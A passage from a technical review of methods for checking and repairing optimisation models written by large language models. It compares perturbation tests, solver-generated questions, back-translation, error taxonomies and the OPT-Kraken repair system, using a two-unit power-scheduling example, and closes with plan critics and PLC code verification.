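| Structured prompt | 93.7% / 31.1% | 53.2% / 3.7% | 95.6% / 73.9% | 87.7% / 59.6% |
| With rewriting after solver errors | 99.5% / 31.1% | 97.4% / 5.8% | 98.0% / 75.4% | 88.7% / 60.6% |
| With perturbation tests | 100% / 31.1% | 97.4% / 5.8% | 98.0% / 79.8% | 88.7% / 62.6% |

On RetailOpt-190, Claude's gain in correct drafts came entirely from the structured prompt. Rewriting and perturbation tests made the remaining drafts solvable but didn't make any more of them correct. Silent failures therefore rose from 49.5% of Claude's drafts with the direct prompt to 68.9% with the full system. This can leave an operator worse off, because a draft that crashes can't produce a wrong schedule.

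On MAMO-ComplexLP, perturbation tests raised Claude's score by 4.4 percentage points, more than any other step. They led to 11 corrections and 2 regressions.

The difference comes from the kinds of mistakes the LLMs make. MAMO-ComplexLP descriptions average about 459 tokens, and their constraints are largely separate. A typical error is a missing constraint or cost term, which leaves one number with no effect on the answer. RetailOpt-190 descriptions average about 2,900 tokens, and their constraints interact. For example, shelf life limits how much stock is worth holding, which changes how much storage the retailer needs and when to order.

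In such problems, an LLM often includes every part but connects some of them wrongly. A common mistake is to reverse the direction of substitution. When premium stock could serve customers who wanted the basic product, leading LLMs reversed this rule about 35% of the time in pilot tests. The reversed draft still uses every price, capacity and demand figure, so it responds to the test much as a correct draft would. The draft that counts unit B's capacity while B is off is a small example of this kind of error.

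The results by problem family also show that a correct optimal value is weak evidence of a faithful formulation. With the full system, Claude scored 95% on the basic retail problems and 0% on a family that differs from them mainly in its tighter storage and supply limits. If a draft states a limit wrongly, the optimal value changes only when that limit binds, so some of the drafts scored as correct on the basic problems may contain hidden errors.

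### False alarms

A perturbation test can also reject a correct draft. Suppose the operator has a third unit, C, that produces 10 to 40 MW at $90 per megawatt-hour. It is too expensive to run, so the best schedule still costs $2,200. Multiplying C's capacity by 0.001 doesn't change that total, so ReLoop would report the capacity limit as missing. It could also report a small cost as missing. If starting unit B costs $50, the correct total is $2,250, and almost removing the start-up cost changes it by only 2.2%.

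Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, rebuilt ReLoop's test and ran it on 326 correct formulations from NL4Opt. The test flagged 54.9% of them. They also prove that changing the threshold can't solve the problem, because the test flags some correct formulations at any threshold above zero and flags nothing at a threshold of zero.

False alarms do harm when a system acts on them automatically. Li and Hai had Qwen2.5-7B write eight drafts for each of MAMO's easier problems. Choosing the most common optimal value gave a correct answer for 43.6% of the problems. When they first removed every draft that the threshold test flagged, the share fell to 29.8%, because many of those drafts were correct.

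A second outside test found a different weakness in ReLoop's perturbation test, which often reached no decision. In *ORSMT*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 18,204 outputs from Qwen2.5 models, each meant to contain a written formulation and code for it. An exact logical comparison proved that the formulation and code stated different problems in 1,905 outputs. The perturbation test flagged 324 of these, missed 51 and reached no decision on the other 1,530.

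The test reached a decision on only 803 of all the outputs, and it also flagged 369 whose formulation and code matched. These totals imply that it flagged at least 86% of the matching outputs it could decide, about the same rate as for the mismatches, so a flag did not indicate that the formulation and code differed. Some of the flags on matching outputs may still be right, because a formulation and its code can both leave out the same requirement.

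### Tests that a correct draft cannot fail

Li and Hai replace the threshold with rules that follow from optimisation theory. For example, lowering a minimum requirement gives the solver more schedules to choose from, so it can't raise the cost. A draft that breaks such a rule is certainly wrong, provided the system has interpreted each number correctly.

These are three such tests on the two-unit example.

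| Change | Correct draft | Faulty draft |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the reserve from 30 to 5 MW | cost falls to $1,800 | reversed reserve inequality: becomes infeasible |
| Set demand and reserve to zero | cost is zero | A's minimum applies even when A is off: becomes infeasible |
| Swap all the data of units A and B | cost stays at $2,200 | code divides B's price by ten: cost moves from $1,160 to $940 |

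The swap test can catch an error of scale, where the draft consistently multiplies a number by a constant. Li and Hai prove that tests changing one number at a time can't detect such an error without a reference formulation to compare with. A swap exposes it because the faulty factor stays with unit B while the data move. The 3 MW draft also has an error of scale, but the error is in the reserve, which has no counterpart to swap with, so this test misses it too.

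Their system has two other rules that would help. Each number that the LLM extracts must appear in the description, which rules out a 3 where the text has 30. The formulation must then refer to each quantity by name, so the LLM can't put a different number into a constraint.

To measure how many errors the tests catch, Li and Hai inserted 6,947 errors, one at a time, into the 326 correct formulations. Each figure is the share of drafts that the tests flagged.

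| Inserted error | Threshold test | Li and Hai's tests, with a reference formulation | Li and Hai's tests, without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing constraint | 86.8% | 42.9% | 0% |
| Missing cost term | 89.8% | 44.2% | 19.9% |
| Reversed inequality | 63.6% | 73.3% | 49.6% |
| One number ten times too large | 78.4% | 38.8% | 38.5% |
| Minimise and maximise confused | 56.4% | 100% | 100% |
| None | 54.9% | 0% | 0% |

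As the last row shows, the threshold test flags more than half of the drafts with nothing wrong, which makes its high scores less impressive. Li and Hai's tests raise no false alarms here, but they catch no missing constraints without a reference formulation, which an operator would normally not have. Without one, the system has to read the structure from the draft itself, and a missing constraint leaves no trace there.

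The errors are also artificial, with one inserted in each draft. Of the errors in the eight classes that the tests can in principle detect, 23.8% left the optimal value unchanged, so even a comparison with the known answer would have missed them. Li and Hai's tests, which used a reference formulation, caught 40.4% of these. A full set of tests takes about 25 solver calls and 0.014 seconds for a small model, so running time is no reason to skip them.

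The guarantee against false alarms depends on knowing what each number means, and in practice an LLM supplies that information. Li and Hai looked at 155 LLM-written drafts that had the right optimal value but failed a test. About 23% had real defects. In the rest, the LLM had mislabelled a number, for example by treating a rate per unit as a total requirement.

Li and Hai's rule for requirements needs extra care in power scheduling because it assumes a minimum, such as "at least 90 MW", while a power balance is an equality. The correct two-unit model from the third section becomes infeasible when demand falls to 15 MW, so a test that treated demand as a minimum would wrongly mark it as faulty.

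### Asking the LLM about small cases

LLMs are much better at judging one concrete schedule than at checking a whole formulation. *VeriSimpl* (Abdul Rahman, Andrade Cuellar and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a solver to generate individual solutions for an LLM to judge. The LLM first writes up to ten draft formulations. For each constraint in a draft, the solver looks for one solution that satisfies the constraint with room to spare, one that only just satisfies it and one that breaks it. The LLM then reads the problem description and judges whether each solution is allowed. The system compares the LLM's answers with the draft.

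For the 3 MW draft, the solver could return a schedule with unit A at 90 MW and unit B off as one that satisfies the reserve. An LLM that reads the description carefully finds 10 MW of spare capacity where the operator wants 30 MW, and answers that the schedule doesn't satisfy the reserve. The disagreement lowers the draft's score.

A second kind of question tests the objective. The LLM is given all the values in the solver's optimal solution except one and has to work out the missing value. For the draft with swapped prices from the second section, the LLM should get $2,600 using the prices in the description, not the $2,800 obtained from the draft. Finally, the system solves the draft with the highest score.

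With GPT-4o, this raised average accuracy over four benchmarks from 56.6% for a direct prompt to 65.5%. With DeepSeek's R1, the average rose from 62.5% to 72.8%. Both models are old, and two of the benchmarks are small, with 62 and 17 problems.

A draft that passes every question is more likely to be right, but how much more depends on the LLM and the problems:

| | All selected drafts that are correct | Drafts passing every question that are correct | Correct drafts that pass every question |
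|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, NL4Opt | 88.1% | 92.7% | 32.1% |
| R1, NL4Opt | 88.8% | 95.7% | 38.2% |
| GPT-4o, IndustryOR | 45.8% | 83.3% | 22.7% |
| R1, IndustryOR | 67.7% | 76.5% | 21.3% |

On the industry problems, about one in four of R1's fully approved drafts was still wrong. Most correct drafts also failed at least one question, so an engineer would have to review many good drafts.

The solver writes these questions from the draft, and the LLM that wrote the draft also answers them. In one scheduling problem, the LLM misunderstood what a shift's "start time" meant in both the draft and its answers, so the two agreed. Abdul Rahman and colleagues also point out that no question covers a requirement that the draft omits. In the draft without a reserve, the LLM would notice the shortage only by luck, while judging a schedule that the solver produced to test another constraint.

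### Simulators and solution checkers

A separate program can also do the checking. NEMO compares the optimisation model with a simulator that an LLM writes independently. A simulator takes a schedule, works through what would happen and returns the cost and any violations. It doesn't have to search for the best schedule, so it can follow the problem description more directly than a formulation can. Similarly, CP-SynC, a system for constraint problems, has an LLM generate a checker that accepts or rejects the generated model's solutions.

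In the two-unit example, either program could reject the $1,800 schedule because it has only 10 MW in reserve. Unlike a perturbation test, either program would catch the missing constraint, the 3 MW error and the reserve that counts units that are off, because all three drafts return this schedule and the program needs only the schedule.

This works only if the LLM reads the description correctly when it writes the second program. Writing separate code helps catch slips, such as a wrong index or a mistyped number, because the LLM is unlikely to make the same slip twice. It is less effective when a sentence in the description is misleading, because even a different LLM may misread it in the same way. When the checker is written from the draft's formulation instead of the description, as in FrontierOR, anything the formulation omits is also missing from the checker.

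A checker can also miss errors because it tests only the solution that the draft returns. Suppose demand is 70 MW and the draft requires 50 MW of reserve instead of 30. The correct schedule runs A alone for $1,400. The draft's schedule runs A at 50 MW and B at 20 MW for $1,800. This schedule meets every real requirement, so the checker accepts it and the operator pays $400 too much.

The remedy is to test other schedules as well. If the checker accepts A alone at 70 MW and that schedule is cheaper than the draft's "optimum", the draft must be too strict. A program can try many schedules this way for a small problem, but only a tiny fraction of them for a large grid. Earlier schedules known to work are good candidates.

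### Running the draft where it will be used

Some models have to work with others. The owner of a power plant, for example, may keep its costs private and use its model to negotiate with a coordinator, which announces a price and receives a proposed output in return. *OptiLoop* (Xu, Wang and Dinh, 2026) tests LLM-written models inside such a process, using examples from supply chains where two parties have to agree on orders. In each round, both parties solve their own models, then the coordinator averages the two plans and adjusts its prices. The rounds repeat until the plans agree.

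Suppose the owner of unit B uses a draft with the wrong sign on the price, so it treats the price as a cost. If an engineer tests the draft alone with a price of zero, B stays off. That is correct because running B costs $40 per megawatt-hour, so the test misses the mistake. At a price of $60, a correct model offers 60 MW, but the draft still keeps B off, which reveals the mistake.

OptiLoop runs the draft for up to 300 rounds against a partner model that engineers wrote by hand. It then applies eleven checks. Some test behaviour, such as whether the proposed order moves the right way when the price rises or whether the plan is all zeros. Others inspect the code for errors such as a cost in the data that the code never uses, or one that multiplies a fixed number instead of a decision variable. An LLM reads the results and decides whether to accept the draft, make a small change to the code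 or rewrite the formulation.

The tests used 40 scenarios with five runs each. A local model counts as correct if its objective value is within 0.1% of a hand-written model's, and the joint plan counts as correct if its cost is within 0.1% of the best possible.

| | Local model correct | Joint plan correct |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 45.0% | 48.0% |
| With syntax checks and a test solve | 66.0% | 68.5% |
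| With coordination tests and repair | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| With lessons from earlier scenarios | 93.0% | 89.0% |

The coordination tests and repairs raised the figure from 66% to 80%. Giving the LLM notes on mistakes and fixes from 40 training scenarios raised it further to 93%. Those scenarios share many building blocks with the test scenarios, so the notes might help less on a new kind of problem.

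Code checks and behaviour checks found different errors. Xu and colleagues looked at 13 scenarios in which the draft was still wrong after passing or exhausting the ordinary checks. Code checks alone led to 4 successful repairs, behaviour checks alone to 5, and both together to 8.

Engineers write the checks and the partner model, so these don't share the draft's mistakes. But the partner model contains no information about the private problem. If the draft leaves out one of the owner's own limits and still responds sensibly to prices, the process may finish normally with a wrong plan. The LLM that interprets the results relies on the same description as the draft.

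With the full system, 14 of the 200 runs still failed. Some drafts had the wrong overtime cost, which mattered only at production levels the short test didn't reach. Others followed a reasonable reading of an ambiguous description, and only the person who wrote it could say which reading was meant.

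## Comparing the model with the problem text

Many of the tests in the previous section miss requirements that the draft model leaves out. The problem description still contains these requirements, so several systems compare the model with it directly. The model should cover every requirement in the description and contain nothing that lacks a source there.

| Faulty draft of the two-unit example | What the comparison finds |
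|---|---|
| No reserve constraint | a requirement in the text has no counterpart in the model |
| u_B = 0, left over from a maintenance day | a part of the model has no source in the text |
| Reserve of 3 MW | the text has 30 |
| Prices of the two units swapped | the text links $20 to unit A, the model links it to unit B |
| Reserve in the formulation but not in the code | the formulation and the code differ |

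Comparing the model with the problem text can find a fault before it affects the results. If demand is 60 MW, unit A can meet it alone with 40 MW to spare, so the draft without a reserve constraint returns the correct schedule at the correct cost of $1,200. Checking that schedule reveals no error, but the missing constraint will matter when demand rises to 90 MW. But because the problem text is in ordinary language, an LLM has to do most of the comparing, and it can misread the text.

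### Translating the model back into words

Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SAC-Opt*, compare the text and the code one constraint at a time:

1. An LLM lists the parameters, variables, constraints and objective in the description, with one sentence for each constraint.
2. It writes a separate piece of code for each sentence.
3. It then reads each piece of code and writes a new sentence for what the code does.
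4. Another prompt asks whether the old and new sentences agree. If they don't, the LLM rewrites only that piece of code, for up to five rounds.

If the reserve inequality is reversed in the code, the new sentence should have "at most 30 MW" where the old one has "at least 30 MW". With GPT-4o, these corrections raised the share of correct answers from 50.5% to 63.8% on IndustryOR and from 63.8% to 79.6% on MAMO-ComplexLP. Average accuracy was 6.9 percentage points lower when the sentences were compared using a standard similarity measure instead of the LLM. One likely reason is that "at least 30 MW" and "at most 30 MW" score as almost identical on such a measure.

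The LLM that translates the code back is also given the full description and the original sentence, as a guide to style. It is prompted to rely only on the code, but it may still repeat what the code was supposed to do. Hiding the original text would make the test stricter.

The method also depends on the list from the first step. If the list omits the reserve, code that omits it too will match the list, and the loop will end. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the lists for 171 harder problems and found errors in 8, mostly in parameters or variables. They did not check the LLM's yes-or-no answers against human judgement.

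A description may also leave out rules that any specialist would assume. In a pipe network, for example, the water that enters a junction must also leave it. *Opt-Verifier* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has an LLM name the standard problem that the description resembles, its variant and the constraints it should have. Another LLM call derives the same kind of outline from the finished model, and a third compares the two. The system also checks the solution by having one LLM call explain the numbers in plain words and another look for anything impossible, such as more water leaving a reservoir than entering it.

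How much each check helps depends on the problems. On IndustryOR, with GPT-4o mini, removing the outline comparison lowered accuracy from 45.0% to 29.0%, while removing the solution check lowered it to 41.0%. On MAMO-ComplexLP, the same removals lowered accuracy from 66.7% to 55.2% and 53.1%, respectively.

Liu and colleagues also tested the judges directly on 30 correct models and 270 that they had deliberately corrupted. They report a precision of 83 to 93%, depending on the check and the difficulty of the problem. But 90% of the models were corrupted, so a judge that rejected every model would have a precision of 90% and miss no errors. The test of the outline comparison used outlines that people had prepared, so it skipped the step where an LLM has to understand the problem text.

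### Looking for known kinds of error

*OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the LLM a list of 83 error types that operations research specialists drew up. Of these, 18 concern the objective, 18 the variables, 31 the constraints and 16 the code. Examples include allowing a fractional number of trucks and turning "exactly two" into "at most two".

A coordinating LLM decides which of four detectors to call, each specialised in one group of errors. A rule-based program then removes duplicates and ranks the findings, and the system may report nothing. This table compares the system with a single LLM call that had the same list of errors. Both used DeepSeek-V3.2.

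| | Single call | OptArgus |
|---|---|---|
| 484 correct models: no false alarm | 48.3% | 85.3% |
| 1,266 models with one inserted error: top finding in the right group | 72.3% | 76.7% |
| The same models: top finding names the exact error | 33.9% | 40.3% |
| 6,292 real LLM outputs: F1 score | 0.521 | 0.617 |

The F1 score combines the share of faulty outputs that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1. OptArgus improves most on false alarms, but it still flagged about one in seven correct models. When there was an error, its top finding was usually the wrong type of error. An engineer could use the findings as a list of places to look, but a system that automatically acted on the top one would often make the wrong repair.

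### Scoring whole drafts

In *SemOPT*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how well an LLM corrects itself. On IndustryOR, three rounds of self-review fixed 66.7% of the drafts that had crashed or were infeasible, but only 21.4% of the silent failures. They then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to score how well a draft matches the problem description.

For the training examples, an LLM wrote several drafts of each problem, and a program sorted them by whether they gave the known optimal value. Zhou and colleagues also inserted errors into correct drafts. Each training step takes a correct draft C⁺ and a wrong draft C⁻ of the same problem P and reduces this quantity:

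```
loss = −log σ( R(P, C⁺) − R(P, C⁻) )        σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
```

R is the score. The loss is close to zero when the correct draft scores much higher than the wrong one, and it grows when the wrong draft scores higher.

If the first draft scores above a threshold, the system accepts it. Otherwise, it starts a search in which the LLM proposes modelling strategies, then formulations for each strategy, then code. Each finished draft's score counts towards all the choices that led to it, so the search can abandon a bad strategy instead of adjusting equations within it.

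| Share of correct answers | IndustryOR | MAMO-ComplexLP | ComplexOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the draft with the best trained score, no search | 52.4% | 50.5% | 44.4% |
| Search guided by a general LLM | 59.5% | 78.4% | 61.1% |
| Search guided by the trained score | 64.3% | 82.9% | 66.7% |

Most of the gain comes from the search. The trained score adds about five percentage points over a general LLM, which is only two problems on IndustryOR and one on ComplexOR.

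The score is also weakened by its training labels, which can mark a faulty draft as correct. In the 60 MW case above, the draft without a reserve constraint would have been labelled correct because it gives the right cost.

### OPT-Kraken: separate evidence and restricted edits

OPT-Kraken, the repair system from *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (October 2026), takes a finished formulation and its code, then either repairs them or leaves them alone. It works in five steps:

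1. An LLM lists the requirements without seeing the draft. It has to label every clause of the description as a requirement or as background. A separate step collects the data, including units and which value belongs to which item. If the description contains a table, an ordinary program reads it.
2. A single LLM request makes five comparisons: requirements with formulation, formulation with text, formulation with code, data with formulation, and data with code. The LLM doesn't see the solver status or the objective value, so a plausible cost can't influence it.
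3. The system chooses the smallest repair that the evidence supports. It may edit only the code, edit a specific part of the formulation and the matching code, or rebuild the whole model. If the evidence is unclear, it marks the draft as unresolved and doesn't start a repair.
4. For a local repair to the formulation, a program writes down what the LLM may change and rejects any other edit.
5. The new version has to run, and a separate LLM request compares it with the text again. It replaces the old version only if it passes both checks. An infeasible status doesn't count as a failure.

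For the draft with a 3 MW reserve, the restrictions in the fourth step could look like this:

```
source          "keep 30 MW of spare capacity"
may change      the number in the reserve constraint
new value       30 instead of 3
must stay       every other constraint, price, limit and switch
```

If none of the restricted repairs passes, the system may try one freer rewrite, which has to pass the same audit. On average, the process takes 3.65 LLM calls and about 16 seconds per draft.

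### Corrections and regressions

The main test used 801 drafts that DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote for six benchmarks. OPT-Kraken raised the share of drafts with the right answer from 44.8% to 64.9%. It corrected 163 of the 442 wrong drafts and made 2 of the 359 correct ones wrong, a regression rate of 0.6%.

The researchers compared it with simpler prompts. In each row, the same LLM wrote and repaired the drafts.

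| LLM and method | Wrong drafts corrected | Correct drafts spoiled | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, "find and fix" prompt | 21.3% | 0.3% | 44.8% | 56.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, step-by-step prompt | 25.6% | 2.8% | 44.8% | 57.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, separate diagnosis, repair and review | 26.7% | 8.4% | 44.8% | 55.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, OPT-Kraken | 36.9% | 0.6% | 44.8% | 64.9% |
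| GPT-5.6 Sol, "find and fix" prompt | 7.9% | 6.6% | 51.2% | 51.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OPT-Kraken | 29.9% | 0.0% | 51.2% | 65.7% |

More rounds of unrestricted checking corrected more wrong drafts but also spoiled more correct ones. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the simple prompt gained only 0.5 percentage points because the two effects nearly cancelled out, while OPT-Kraken gained 14.5. If a is the accuracy before the repair, r the share of wrong drafts corrected and g the share of correct drafts spoiled, then:

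```
change in accuracy = (1 − a)·r − a·g

GPT-5.6 Sol, simple prompt:  0.488 × 7.9 − 0.512 × 6.6  ≈  3.9 − 3.4  =  0.5 points
```

Regressions matter more as drafts improve, because there are more correct drafts to spoil. If 90% of the drafts were correct at the start and r and g stayed the same, the simple prompt would lower accuracy by about five percentage points.

OPT-Kraken's verdicts are also useful when it leaves a draft unchanged. Of DeepSeek's 801 drafts, 55.2% had the wrong answer, but the rate was 8.5% (26 of 307) among those in which OPT-Kraken found no error.

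However, most of the improvement came from fixing the code or how it reported the result, rather than from correcting misread texts. Code and reporting errors made up about 74% of the classified errors in the DeepSeek drafts that OPT-Kraken corrected, and 66% in those from GPT-5.6 Sol. Missing constraints made up 1.8% for DeepSeek and none for GPT-5.6 Sol, so these results are weak evidence of how well the system would restore a missing reserve.

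The results for four LLMs that other researchers trained for optimisation modelling are more relevant. Missing constraints made up 11 to 18% of the errors in their drafts, and faulty balance equations another 16 to 30%. OPT-Kraken corrected only 10 to 15% of the wrong answers on these drafts, with at most 1.0% regression.

### Right answers from unfaithful models

These accuracy figures depend on optimal values, which can be right even when the model is unfaithful to the problem text. *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* reports in Appendix C.1 that reviewers read all 359 of DeepSeek's original drafts that had the right value and found four (1.1%) unfaithful. One omitted the requirement to use at least five large boxes, but this didn't change the optimal value because the best solution used six.

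Li and colleagues found far more such cases when specialists reviewed the outputs of 13 LLMs. Overall, 580 of the 4,788 matching values (about 12%) came from unfaithful models, with shares ranging from 1.0% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 31.1% for ORLM. SIRL, trained with feedback from a solver, matched the optimal value more often than any other LLM (90.3%), yet 20.4% of its matches were unfaithful. The 1.1% figure may therefore be much too low for other LLMs and problems, since it comes from one LLM and one set of problems.

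The appendix also reports a review of drafts that originally had the wrong value. Reviewers compared 339 of these drafts with the problem text, before and after OPT-Kraken processed them, without knowing which version they were reading. Of the 330 drafts on which they reached a clear verdict, 9 (2.7%) were faithful before processing and 171 (51.8%) were faithful after. The 9 drafts that were already faithful had still been marked wrong, which can happen, for example, when the benchmark's own answer is wrong.

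This second sample contained only drafts that OPT-Kraken had selected for follow-up, and left out the 103 wrong drafts it had labelled clean or probably clean. The share of faithful models after repair would probably be lower across all 442 wrong drafts.

### Can an LLM catch its own misreading?

The main objection to all these methods is that the LLM judge may misread the text in the same way as the LLM that wrote the draft. Suppose an LLM wrongly interprets the text as allowing the 30 MW of spare capacity to include units that are off. It writes that rule into the draft, lists the same rule as a requirement and then reports that the two match. Checking that the quoted sentence appears in the text doesn't catch the error, because the sentence is there. In OPT-Kraken's main test, DeepSeek V4 Flash both wrote the drafts and did all the LLM checking.

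Some evidence supports this concern. With the "find and fix" prompt, DeepSeek left about half of its wrong drafts unchanged. In Wang and colleagues' tests, three LLMs failed on the same five problems.

OPT-Kraken's LLM lists the requirements before it sees the draft, so the draft can't influence its reading. When the researchers replaced the separate lists and the five comparisons with a direct search for errors, final accuracy fell from 64.9% to 50.2%, and regressions rose from 0.6% to 3.3%. The LLM can therefore find many more of its own errors by comparing separate lists than by searching for errors directly. But the experiment removed the lists and the comparisons together, and most of the corrected errors were in the code, so it doesn't show that an LLM will read a confusing sentence correctly the second time.

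Another option is to use a different LLM as the judge. Zhou and colleagues had three judges score drafts from GPT-4.1 Nano. Each figure is the chance that a correct draft scores higher than a wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Judge | NL4Opt | MAMO-ComplexLP | ComplexOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano, the author of the drafts | 0.596 | 0.701 | 0.611 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 0.546 | 0.619 | 0.576 |
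| Qwen3-4B after training | 0.744 | 0.820 | 0.833 |

Using a different LLM as the judge didn't help by itself, but training it on correct and wrong drafts did. Even the trained judge would rank about one in four pairs the wrong way round on NL4Opt. These are small models, and a stronger independent judge might do better.

Fixed rules about edits limit the damage from a misreading but can't detect the misreading itself. When the LLM made local repairs without these rules, final accuracy fell to 57.8% and regressions rose from 2 spoiled drafts to 4 (1.1%). These numbers are too small to show that the rules prevent regressions. The evidence that the rules help with corrections is stronger. In a separate test, restricted repairs corrected 11 of 40 faulty drafts, while unrestricted repairs corrected 3 of the same 40.

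If the LLM misreads a sentence every time, a person has to catch the mistake. The list of requirements makes this easier, because an engineer can check a page of short sentences against the description much faster than a page of solver code.

### When the text is ambiguous or incomplete

Sometimes the problem text allows more than one model. In the description of the two-unit example, the units must together keep 30 MW of spare capacity. Without the word "together", this requirement could also mean 30 MW on each running unit.

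| Demand | 30 MW together | 30 MW on each running unit |
|---|---|---|
| 90 MW | A at 70 MW, B at 20 MW, $2,200 | the same |
| 95 MW | A at 75 MW, B at 20 MW, $2,300 | A at 70 MW, B at 25 MW, $2,400 |

A test at 90 MW can't distinguish the two readings, and at 95 MW only the operator can say which schedule is right.

The benchmarks also contain such texts. The reviewers could not decide whether the model was faithful in 9 of the 339 drafts in the second review. One description said that aircraft must not land before a certain time, but also gave a penalty for landing early. Two others did not make clear whether the numbers of people or pills had to be whole. OPT-Kraken can make mistakes on this last question. The classified findings behind its regressions on DeepSeek's drafts were all about changing variables from fractional to whole numbers.

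The published results provide less evidence of how well detectors handle ambiguity. Li and colleagues kept only problems with clear descriptions, so OptArgus could raise more false alarms on the documents engineers receive in practice.

Missing information causes a different problem. In three benchmark problems with start-up costs, the drafts started with all the units off, although the text didn't specify this. The assumption affected the costs, and OPT-Kraken didn't remove it.

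The systems also treat missing rules differently. Opt-Verifier adds constraints that are standard for the type of problem, while OPT-Kraken looks for parts of the model that have no source in the text. Adding standard constraints can restore a forgotten power-balance constraint, but it can also add a rule from a different problem, as when an LLM required the travelling purchaser to visit every city. Requiring a source in the text avoids that mistake but can remove a rule that the problem's writer thought too obvious to mention.

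For a safety-relevant model, it is better to record where each part comes from and let the operator settle the doubtful ones:

| Part of the model | Source | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Output equals 90 MW | stated in the text | compare the number |
| Output can't be negative | standard rule | engineer confirms |
| Reserve applies to the units together | one of two readings | ask the operator |
| Unit B was off in the previous hour | assumption | ask the operator |

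In the published tests, none of the five systems put such questions to the person who wrote the description. OPT-Kraken's "unresolved" label, which applied to 171 of DeepSeek's 442 wrong drafts, comes closest. But the label covers all kinds of doubt, so an operator would also need to know which sentence caused the doubt and how it could be read.

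## Using the loop for plans and industrial control code

An LLM can write a formulation for a solver, which then finds the decision. It can also write the plan itself, or a program that controls a machine. The check is then simpler because it applies directly to the draft. But the system loses a solver's ability to prove that no better answer exists or that the requirements have no solution.

### Plans and critics

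Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, proposed a verification loop for plans called LLM-Modulo:

1. The LLM reads the problem and proposes a complete plan.
2. A bank of critics checks the plan. Hard critics test correctness, such as whether each action is possible at that point and whether the resources suffice. Soft critics judge style and preferences, and may themselves be LLMs.
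3. A controller combines the critics' complaints into a new prompt, and the LLM proposes another plan.
4. The loop ends when every hard critic accepts the plan or the attempts run out.

A hard critic is a validator. Its feedback can be a bare rejection, a list of every fault or a suggested correction.

Suppose the LLM proposes a schedule for the two-unit example with A at 85 MW and B off. The demand critic reports a shortage of 5 MW, and the reserve critic reports 15 MW of spare capacity where the operator wants 30. If the LLM received only the demand report, it might raise A to 90 MW, which would reduce the reserve further. The two reports together are grounds for turning on B. The LLM then proposes A at 60 MW and B at 30 MW, and this schedule passes every critic.

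A critic is sound if it never accepts a plan that breaks the rules it tests. If all the hard critics are sound, every accepted plan satisfies those rules, however many bad plans the LLM proposed first. The LLM determines only how often the loop finds a plan. If the loop finds none, a valid plan may still exist. An accepted plan also may not be the best one. The schedule above costs $2,400, $200 more than the optimum.

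As with any validator, this guarantee covers only the rules put into the critics. Kambhampati and colleagues get these rules from experts, who build the critics' model of the domain once with an LLM's help, and from users, who fill gaps in the description of each problem.

They prefer critics to a solver because critics are easier to combine and can include simulators, but they acknowledge that a solver can be orders of magnitude more efficient on problems that suit it. Unit commitment is such a problem, so critics make more sense for plans that are hard to express as an optimisation model.

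### Travel plans, from 2024 to 2026

In TravelPlanner, a 2024 benchmark, models must write complete itineraries, such as a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for $1,400. Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, turned the benchmark's rules into critics and allowed up to ten rounds. On 180 queries, GPT-4-Turbo's share of fully correct plans rose from 4.4% to 20.6%. The system still delivered a plan for every query, so a traveller would have needed the critics' verdict to know whether the plan followed the rules.

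Later systems did much better on the same queries. *TriFlow* (2025) reached 91.1% with GPT-4o and at most eight rounds of refinement. GPT-4o is not much newer than GPT-4-Turbo, so most of the gain probably came from the system around the LLM. Others used a solver. In *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (2024), Z3 searched for the itinerary for up to 30 minutes per query.

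Current models still struggle with harder trips. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 LLM agents on 533 solvable trips and scored the results with fixed rules. The best agent, GPT-5.6, produced a fully correct plan for 46.2% of the trips, and the median agent did so for 6.6%. GPT-5.6 was weakest on needs that the traveller had not stated, which it met in 46.3% of the trips that had any. It passed every other kind of check at least 86.7% of the time. The scoring program uses a fixed list of facilities for each type of traveller, such as elderly people, so some failures may be reasonable guesses that differ from the list.

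More general planning tests show the same gap between passing most checks and passing all of them. In *PlanningBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 passed 92.4% of the checks on average, but it passed every check on only 63.2% of the tasks.

Newer LLMs can solve many planning tasks by themselves. Kambhampati and colleagues had argued that LLMs could not do this, and in their tests only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new tasks in eight standard planning domains and checked every plan with VAL, a validation program. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, while the best conventional planner solved 234 with 30 minutes per task. GPT-3.5 solved none. Gemini still failed on 115 tasks, so its plans need to be checked with a validator. Any valid plan counted as a solution, and conventional planners are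 still clearly better at finding the shortest one.

A critic that matches the written rules can still be wrong if the rules themselves are wrong. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM to turn a written policy into small checking programs that run while an agent works. On telephone-support tasks, these programs raised the success rate of Qwen3-30B from 32.2% to 42.1%. A review of some of the agent's runs then showed that the policy was incomplete. For example, it allowed "at most 2GB" of extra data where the tasks required exactly 2GB. Adding rules learned from those runs raised the success rate to 71.1%.

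### A motor program goes through the checks

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a computer that runs industrial equipment. It repeats a short cycle called a scan, in which it reads its inputs, runs the program and updates its outputs. Engineers often write PLC programs in Structured Text, a language defined by an international standard.

LLM4PLC (2024) was an early system that returned compiler and model-checker messages to an LLM so that it could repair its code, with a user guiding the process. Agents4PLC divided the work among several LLM agents and added PLCverif to the loop. PLCverif, from the physics laboratory CERN, translates PLC programs into a form that model checkers such as nuXmv can analyse. *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026) describes it as the most mature open-source tool of its kind.

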